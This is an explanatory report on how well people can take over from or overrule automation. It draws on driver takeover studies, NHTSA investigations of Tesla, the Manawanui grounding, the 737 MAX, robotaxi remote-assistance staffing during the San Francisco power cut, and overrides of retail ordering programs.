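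Some vehicles give passengers almost no way to take over. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified the car. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. It therefore has to handle emergencies by itself or with help from staff elsewhere.

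### From touching the wheel to controlling the car

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Most measured the time from a takeover request, or from the start of an emergency, to the driver's first steering or braking. The average times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, with a mean of 2.7.

A driver can touch the controls well before she understands the traffic around her. Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting one to 20 seconds, and asked them to reconstruct the final scene. They placed the other cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about seven to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

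Drivers take longer still to regain steady control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to hold a stable position in the lane. The table converts these times to distance at 120 km/h, a typical motorway speed.

| What the driver has achieved | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First steering or braking, on average | 2.7 s | 90 m |
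| A good idea of where the other cars are | 7 to 12 s | 230 to 400 m |
| A good idea of how fast they are moving | 20 s or more | 670 m or more |
| Stable position in the lane | 35 to 40 s | 1,170 to 1,330 m |

These figures come from different experiments and the stages overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the delay. A driver can brake for a stopped lorry without knowing what is in the next lane, but if she swerves, she may hit a car she hasn't yet noticed.

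The average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, whom a safe design has to protect. Suppose individual times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 and follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long upper tail that reaction times usually show. One driver in 20 would then take more than 5.2 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 170 metres. One in 100 would take more than seven seconds, and one in 1,000 more than the ten seconds in the UN rules. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, so a distraction that raises the average probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

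Drivers took longer to resume control when they held a phone or other device, or when they had been doing something that required looking away from the road. They were faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request. They were also faster in urgent situations, so some of the delay is a choice. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace in a simulator, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds before reaching an obstacle reacted faster than those who had seven, but generally drove worse.

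Most of these results come from simulators, where participants know that something is likely to happen and that a crash can't hurt them. The lack of danger could make them respond more slowly than they would on a road, but expecting an event probably makes them faster. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded sooner if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. A driver whose car has driven itself without a problem for a year has not had that practice.

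Drivers may also misjudge how ready they are. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants covered about six kilometres in automated and manual modes, rated their own awareness and responded to hazards. Under automation they rated their awareness higher, yet they travelled further before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Drivers' own reports would therefore be a poor basis for deciding when they are no longer fit to supervise the car.

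### Why more automation can make failures worse

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, then tested whether performance rose or fell with the ranking. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it tended to perform worse, and they had a poorer understanding of the situation.

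The losses were most likely when a design went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them. A chart display that highlights shoals leaves the officer to choose a course, so she has to work out where the ship is and what lies around it. If a program proposes the course, she can accept it without doing either. This saves her effort on ordinary voyages, but when the program fails, she first has to work out where the ship is.

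Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The pooled result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, because it relies on ranking systems by how automated they are, which doesn't measure how much they differ. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning found no such trade-off when they tested professional operators in realistic nuclear power plant simulators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that those experiments had not properly tested the effect. The dispute matters for shipping because a trained officer on a familiar bridge may resemble a plant operator more than a student in a laboratory. An ordinary motorist has much less training.

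### Unexpected manoeuvres by Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the car. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) asks whether some manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" when FSD performs them unexpectedly. If they do, even an attentive driver may have no time to intervene.

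The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports involved cars that entered junctions against a red light or moved into oncoming lanes. Six of the red-light incidents were crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA, and in at least some cases the car seemed to have stopped fully before setting off. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

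An invented example shows how little time a supervisor can have. An automated car approaches a red light at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second. It has to start braking about 67 metres before the line to stop comfortably, or 29 metres before it if it brakes hard. A driver who expects the car to stop has no sign of trouble until it passes the 67-metre point without braking, and she must be braking by the 29-metre point. That gives her 1.9 seconds to notice, decide and move her foot.

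She could intervene earlier, but then she would often cancel a stop the car was about to make correctly, so a supervisor has to wait a little longer before braking than she would if she were driving. A display of the car's planned actions would help. If it showed at 150 metres that the car had classified the light as green, she would have about six seconds to respond. According to some of the complaints, FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and NHTSA is examining this as well.

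The time a driver has to take control depends heavily on the manoeuvre. Suppose a car waiting at a red light pulls away at two metres per second squared. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds will stop it within about three metres, probably before it meets crossing traffic. A driver who looks up after four seconds will already be 16 metres into the junction. On a two-lane road, a car drifting sideways at one metre a second may cross the centre line in less than a second. If both cars are travelling at 90 km/h, an oncoming car 100 metres away is two seconds from impact.

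For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. This is a fair test of whether supervision is possible, but it doesn't show how often real drivers are attentive. In 2025 Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, told Tesla she was concerned that a new function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD, which requires continuous supervision.

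Like the news reports of GPS accidents, these incident counts don't give a rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the mileage.

### Poor visibility and late warnings

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for them and alert the driver. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis. This stage follows a preliminary investigation and can lead to a forced recall if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not act (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*).

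The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents. It believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

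A driver can see fog or glare, but she can't see what the cameras are missing, and a car that holds its speed and lane appears to be working normally. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent on 2 July 2026, that the drivers may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions or that they needed to intervene. Low sun can also dazzle the driver and the cameras at the same time, so that she has to take over when her own vision is impaired.

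Tesla began work on a software update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Its own analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update. The July request covers the intervals between the onset of poor visibility, its detection, the alert and the handover of control, which determine how much time a driver has.

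Both investigations appear to be still open in early December 2026. The latest published step in the visibility case is the July request. The latest published step in the traffic-violation case is a March extension, recorded in a memo by NHTSA (2026), which gave Tesla until 17 April to answer the question about attentive drivers.

### The loss of HMNZS Manawanui

The crew of the New Zealand navy survey ship Manawanui had minutes to take over but still failed to do so. On 5 October 2024, the ship was mapping the seabed near a reef off Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. Either levers on the bridge or the autopilot could control its two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to steer the ship as well as drive it. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the events from the voyage recorder.

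| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns towards the reef under manual control |
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot |
| 18:13:36 | The officer in charge and his supervisor discuss breakdown drills and preparing the anchors |
| 18:14:47 | The officer sets the thrusters for a right turn; they do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm sounds on the electronic chart; nobody mentions it |
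| 18:15:53 | He sets a sharper angle and raises the power to about 75% |
| 18:15:57 | He reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80% power |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%; the thrusters are still pushing ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The captain arrives and hears that the ship is at full astern and not stopping |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at 10.7 knots |
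| 18:18:23 | The officer reports that he has shut the engines down |
| 18:19:30 | The ship is almost stationary, 365 metres further on |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and soon regains control of the thrusters |

This is mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which state the automation is in. The officer had steered by hand less than two minutes before the failed turn. He noticed the problem, decided what to do and acted before the ship reached the reef, but he had misunderstood the cause. The crew thought the thrusters had failed, though the Court found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering fault.

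Every failed command seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis, because the levers would have had no effect with either a broken thruster or a working autopilot. The ship's steady heading towards the reef could have distinguished the two, because a ship with failed steering would probably have wandered in the wind of 20 to 25 knots.

The attempted override also made the impact worse. The autopilot kept control of the ship's direction, but the extra power evidently still reached the propellers. The ship accelerated from about 6 knots to 10.7, which more than tripled its kinetic energy. It covered the half nautical mile to the reef in about three minutes, instead of the five or so it would have needed at 6 knots.

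The crew could have saved the ship without diagnosing the fault correctly. The first step in the procedure for a thruster failure, which they wrongly suspected, was to leave autopilot, and that would have fixed the real problem. The shipping news site gCaptain reported that Rear Admiral Garin Golding, the head of the navy, made the same point when the interim findings came out. The crew had planned to practise engineering failures that morning but cancelled the drills because the ship was too close to the reef.

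Having more people on the bridge did not solve the problem quickly. The officer in charge was qualified on this ship, but his supervisor and the captain did not hold the required qualification, and the supervisor had not completed all the thruster training. Another qualified officer arrived with the captain. Newcomers heard that the ship was at full astern and not responding, which passed on the mistaken diagnosis. No one asked about taking the ship out of autopilot until nearly ten minutes after the impact.

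Everyone survived, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) identifies a series of human errors as the direct cause and lists twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision, procedures and haste. The Defence Force withheld much of the Court's reasoning about the direct causes, so outsiders can't easily judge how clearly the bridge equipment showed that the autopilot was on. If it didn't show this clearly, the equipment was part of the problem too.

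### The Boeing 737 MAX

One of the Macquarie researchers told Downes that pilots often have longer than drivers to diagnose a fault, but the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners did not. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail.

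The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the stabiliser. But before the first crash, Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the sensor fault set off several other warnings at once. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the switches on his control column, but neither pilot cut the power to the motor. The day before, another crew on the same aircraft had cut the power, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

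Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. American investigators later pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor fault with all the warnings it would cause. The tests therefore measured how well pilots handled a moving stabiliser without the confusion that made the movement hard to recognise.

By the second crash, pilots knew about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently restored the power to get the motor back, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

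## What happens when a few remote staff supervise many vehicles?

Each of the 737 MAX crews was on board the one aircraft it was trying to control. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, has nobody at the wheel. When it needs human help, it contacts an office that may be thousands of kilometres away, where a few dozen people support thousands of vehicles.

Companies connect remote staff to vehicles in three ways. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link. In remote assistance, a person sends advice or permission while the vehicle's software drives. The assistant normally learns of a problem only when the vehicle reports one. In passive monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles and has to notice when something goes wrong.

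In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff, and his office published the replies. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that staff at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, could advise a truck but could not drive it. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its reply, staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. It told Markey that its staff do not passively monitor cars.

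*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres in that time, and one at 65 mph moves almost nine. The report also criticises Waymo because signals take 250 milliseconds to travel between its cars and its staff in the Philippines, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. This objection is weaker, because an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when the car is stationary and staff need several seconds to answer a query.

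Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that assistance and driving are so easy to separate. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person can count as a driver without having an accelerator. In his view, one could say that a Waymo car drops to a lower level of automation that needs human supervision for a few tens of seconds while it requests help.

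### One request, step by step

A request for remote help passes through several steps, each of which can fail. Suppose a robotaxi arrives at a junction where the traffic lights aren't working. Its software can't determine with enough confidence that crossing is safe, so it sends camera images and a question to the remote office. A dispatching program assigns the request to an available staff member, who looks at the images and answers. The car's software then checks the answer against what its sensors currently detect and either acts on it or rejects it.

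| Step | Possible failures |
|---|---|
| The vehicle detects uncertainty | The software misreads the scene without registering any doubt, so it sends no request |
| It sends images and a question | The connection drops, or the images leave out something important |
| It waits | Nobody is free, and the vehicle blocks traffic or the scene changes |
| A person answers | The person misreads the images or the question |
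| The vehicle uses the answer | The software follows bad advice or rejects good advice |

The first failure is the hardest for remote staff to correct because they don't know it has happened. Remote assistance leaves the noticing step of the intervention chain to the same software whose mistakes the person is supposed to catch. The person is in the loop when the car sends a question, but there may be nobody even on the loop, monitoring the car, the rest of the time.

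Remote staff are also too slow to prevent most collisions, and Waymo told Markey that its cars' requests to them are not designed to do so. After one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car had already braked by itself. The child reported minor injuries.

Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, for instance because the obstruction has moved. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car may propose a plan, which the agent can approve or replace. This saves time, but it also makes agents more likely to make commission errors, as Skitka's students did when they followed an aid's incorrect instructions.

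### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

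An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The automated system had acted correctly, but the remote agent's answer reversed its decision. Human drivers in five other vehicles made the same mistake, and four of them passed the bus before the agent replied. The passing traffic may have led the agent to think the bus was inactive, or the images may have been unclear. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

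All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office says this incident casts doubt on that claim. The assurance is more believable when the car can detect the danger itself, as in Waymo's example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But when a car requests help because its software cannot reliably determine whether a bus's signals are active, the software has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

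Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against using staff abroad.

Remote staff can't account for the whole school bus problem, because Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles over a software fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars stopped or stopping for a school bus could set off again while its signals were still on. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after mid-November 2025, by which time Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate. NTSB's preliminary account describes a remote agent's part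 only in the incident of 12 January, so it is unclear how many of the others involved a wrong answer from a remote agent.

### How many vehicles can one person serve?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can serve the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work without help, and the interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes:

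fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a survey boat can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of a person's attention. During those 20 minutes, the person can attend to five other boats, so the fan-out, the number of boats one person can supervise, is six.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the boats need help one at a time and that the person can switch between them instantly. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to a similar model for drones, which reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Queues caused some of the waiting, but the largest delays came from operators who had lost track of what was happening and did not realise that a drone needed them.

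A remote assistant who responds only to requests doesn't have to remember which vehicle needs attention, but she starts each request knowing nothing about the minutes before it. Even drivers inside a vehicle need several seconds to understand the traffic around them.

Better software lengthens the neglect time, so a company can give each person more vehicles. Suppose the software halves how often each vehicle needs help, and the company doubles its fleet without adding staff. The staff are as busy as before on an ordinary day, but if something makes every vehicle need help at once, they face twice as many requests.

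The remaining requests may also be harder. In 2022, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions. According to the company's reply to Markey, they now account for about 6%, because the software has become better at avoiding them. These shares don't show how much the total number of interactions fell, but if the obstacles were the easy cases, the average interaction may now take longer.

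### When the requests arrive together

An invented example shows how quickly a comfortable arrangement can break down. A company runs 200 robotaxis in one city. Each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, which makes 100 minutes of work an hour. Four people are on duty, and on average fewer than two are busy. If requests arrive at random, staff can start on about nine in ten immediately, and the rest typically wait less than 15 seconds.

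Then a fault affects the whole city, and every moving vehicle sends a request every five minutes and stops until it gets an answer. The four staff can answer eight requests a minute between them, enough to keep only 40 vehicles moving. The other 160 are in the queue. Each vehicle waits for about 20 minutes, moves for five and stops again. Half the fleet is at a standstill within about five minutes of the fault.

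The table shows what different remedies would achieve once the queue has settled.

| Arrangement during the fault | Vehicles moving | Vehicles waiting | Length of each wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four staff, a request every 5 minutes | 40 | 160 | 20 minutes |
| Eight staff, a request every 5 minutes | 80 | 120 | 7.5 minutes |
| Four staff, a request every 10 minutes | 80 | 120 | 15 minutes |
| Eight staff, a request every 10 minutes | 160 | 40 | 2.5 minutes |

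To keep all 200 vehicles moving without changing the software, the company would need at least 20 staff, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. If staff instead took only 20 seconds per answer, four people could support 60 moving vehicles rather than 40, but hurried answers are more likely to be wrong.

The figures are invented and illustrate only that requests arrive together. Staffing based on the hourly average works if cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update affects many cars at once.

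### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. They also sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars waited until staff had handled the request.

Some traffic lights had gone out by noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours. From about 5 p.m., the cars sent far more confirmation requests than usual. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them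 back to their depots in waves.

*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported from a city hearing that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, instead says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The count of stoppages is more plausible, because Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds and a car that stopped at several junctions would count more than once. The cars had roughly one long stoppage for every four or five signals they crossed, though some of the stopped cars may have been stuck behind others.

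The stoppages also affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars cleared called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and also faced a queue, waiting 53 minutes on at least one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

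Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo could not handle so many requests at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. The timing supports his view, because the first lights had failed about five hours before the surge, which gave Waymo far more warning than the company in the example above had.

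The software also contributed to the problem by creating the demand for remote help. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Requiring every car to stop and request confirmation at a dead traffic light is cautious for one car, but with hundreds of cars it is safe only if there are enough people to answer or the cars can wait where they cause no harm.

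In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, writes that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve to be classified as a vehicle that can manage without a driver. Waymo's cars are supposed to find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff. The cars that stopped in San Francisco evidently still had a connection and were waiting for a reply, so a slow answer may have been worse than no connection.

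Smith also suspected, before Waymo had explained the delays, that poor handling of the queue could have made them worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting for help. They would do better to free the front car first, or the one blocking a fire engine, but that requires a system that treats the cars as a group.

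These problems were foreseeable. Smith points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency planning for automated transport. He and a colleague had also warned that remote assistants could be overwhelmed. After the power cut, Cummings called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Koopman want companies to meet further permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman noted that an earthquake would have been a more serious test.

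Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. It began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It later told the city that it had also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way of putting urgent problems first. As the invented example suggests, fewer questions can help as much as more staff, but reducing them also removes a human check. If staff almost always answered that it was safe to go, the check caused a lot of delay for little benefit. If they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of traffic, the change gives up some protection. The staff's answers, which Waymo has in its logs, would show which was the case.

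Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes another remedy in its reply to Markey. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and can move work between centres, bring in more people or make fewer robotaxis available. In the example, parking 170 of the 200 vehicles early would leave 30 that the staff could easily support. The parked cars would earn nothing, but they would be at the kerb instead of blocking a junction.

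### What companies disclose about their staffing

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half the agents were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The number of vehicles on the road per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always charging or under repair. The ratio may also have changed since February. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars in November, which is more than its entire fleet in February.

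A ratio of 43 is close to the 50 in the invented example, but agents' workload also depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes. Waymo's cars were making more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 for every hour an agent was on duty. If each trip produced one 30-second request, agents would be busy 28% of the time. With four such requests a trip, they could not keep up even on an ordinary day.

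Waymo had a backlog of requests in San Francisco, although a shared pool of agents should be good at absorbing trouble in a single city. If 70 agents had no other work and answered each request in 30 seconds, they could support 700 cars that each sent a request every five minutes. Perhaps the requests came more often or took longer to answer, or fewer agents were available. The figure of 70 dates from two months after the backlog, and Waymo assigns requests only to agents with the right certification.

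None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their staff intervene. In its letter, Waymo treated its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, even though it gave both of the totals above. The company also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors the ratio, how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. It had disclosed similarly little at a January meeting with the state regulator, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

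The companies argue that competitors could learn from these numbers, and that raw counts of requests are misleading because cars often resolve the requests on their own. The second point is fair, but it is a reason to publish more detail. A regulator could use the peak rate of requests, the longest waits and the share of wrong answers to judge whether a company was ready for an emergency. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations.

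The companies' replies give more detail about working conditions. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo scores its agents on both speed and accuracy. A company needs to know both, but an agent under time pressure may skip the second look that would have shown her the bus's stop arms.

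### A collision with an uncrewed vessel

Companies also operate vessels with nobody on board. At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, one of them, the survey vessel X18, collided with the Iceni Legend in a wind farm 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. X18 was less than five metres long and was carrying out an underwater survey. The Iceni Legend, a 22-metre boat with six people on board, was taking workers to a turbine.

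MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) records clear skies, a low sun, a light swell and a ten-knot wind. The Iceni Legend took on water through its damaged bow but returned to port without help, and nobody was injured. X18 sank and is still on the seabed.

The interim report gives no cause for the collision. It does not describe who was supervising X18, how many other vessels they had to look after or whether anyone tried to intervene, so the collision is not yet evidence for or against remote supervision. MAIB has examined the conditions, the rules for uncrewed vessels, and whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other. By September 2026, it had finished investigating and was drafting its full report.

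## Do people improve on logistics algorithms when they overrule them?

Ships' officers and remote staff often step in too late or not at all. But people in shops, warehouses and delivery vans overrule software every day, so researchers can compare their choices with the software's. These overrides nearly always take effect, because the same person often overrules the software and then packs the box or drives the van, but it is less clear that the person's choice is better.

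### From the algorithm to the box and the van

A hypothetical car-parts shop sells 20 bottles of screenwash a day. Its ordering program runs every night and deliveries take two days, so each order has to cover three days' sales. The program forecasts sales of 60 bottles and adds 15 as safety stock, for a target of 75. The shop's records show 41 bottles in stock, so it needs 34 more. The bottles come in cases of 12, so the program proposes three cases.

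A person may already have changed the forecast. According to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the most common approach in supply-chain companies is to start with a simple statistical forecast and let planners adjust it for anything unusual they have heard about the market.

The shop's manager may then have to approve every line of the order, or the program may send most orders automatically and hold back only exceptions, such as any order twice its usual size. Suppose 12 of the 41 bottles have leaked. The shop then needs four cases, and a manager who has walked past the shelf will know it. An exception rule won't hold back the program's order for three cases, because that is a normal size.

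At the warehouse, a packing program picks the smallest box that will hold the order and lists the items in the sequence to pack them. Nobody approves this plan before the packer carries it out. If the last item won't fit, the packer takes a bigger box. Another program then puts the van's stops in order, and the driver may be free to change the route on the way.

| Where review sits | Example | Main weakness |
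|---|---|---|
| Approval of every item | The manager confirms each line of the order | Hundreds of routine lines leave a few seconds for each |
| Exceptions above a threshold | The program holds back unusually large orders | A wrong order of normal size goes straight through |
| Freedom to deviate | The packer changes the box, or the driver changes the stops | The worker can't see the effects elsewhere |

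The last weakness matters because the three plans depend on one another. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) points out that drivers who rearrange their routes may use more fuel and time, and may no longer be following the order in which the warehouse loaded the van. A driver who visits the last street first, for example, may have to move other customers' parcels to reach the ones for that street.

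### When overrides do more good than harm

Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 orders wrong. A planner reviews them all and changes 150.

| | Program was wrong | Program was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner changes the order | 60 corrected | 90 spoiled | 150 |
| Planner accepts the order | 40 still wrong | 810 still right | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The number of wrong orders rises from 100 to 130. The planner fixes 60% of the program's errors and makes only 10% of its correct orders wrong, but because correct orders outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, she introduces 90 errors while fixing 60.

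If every error costs the same, overrides help only when corrections outnumber new errors:

share of orders wrong × share of those corrected > share of orders right × share of those spoiled

To reduce errors, the planner has to be more likely to change a wrong order than a right one, by a factor larger than the ratio of right orders to wrong ones. She is six times as likely but would need to be more than nine times as likely. If the program got 200 orders wrong, the factor would only have to exceed four, and she would cut the errors to 160. If it got ten wrong, she would correct six, spoil 99 and leave 103 errors. A software upgrade that makes the program more accurate can therefore cause a reviewer who used to reduce errors to increase them, even though she works exactly as before.

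Errors rarely cost the same, so each side of the comparison needs a weight:

corrections × average loss each prevents > new errors × average loss each causes

The planner's 60 corrections save more than her 90 new errors lose if the average correction prevents more than one and a half times the loss that the average new error causes. Suppose each correction prevents an empty shelf that would cost £200, and each new error leaves £50 of surplus stock. Her changes then save £12,000 and cost £4,500, a net gain of £7,500 before subtracting her wages for the time she spends reviewing.

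She could be more useful if she reviewed fewer orders. Suppose the program can pick out 200 doubtful orders that contain 70 of its 100 errors. If she judges these as well as she judged the rest, she will correct 42 errors and spoil 13 good orders, leaving 71 errors in total. But nobody will check the orders containing the other 30 errors, and she may do worse on the doubtful orders if they are hard for people too.

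### Shop managers, planners and buyers

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, by Karel van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), is one of the earlier field studies of how store managers change automated orders. It compared the automated advice with actual orders for 19,417 combinations of product and shop in five supermarkets of one chain. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

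By the program's standards this was a mistake, since stock that arrives early takes up space. But the program didn't account for the labour of unpacking goods and filling shelves, which is harder to fit in on a busy day. The researchers' analysis suggests that the managers improved on the program by allowing for this work and for the sales they would gain from fuller shelves. When the researchers built the managers' habits into a new ordering rule, it spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

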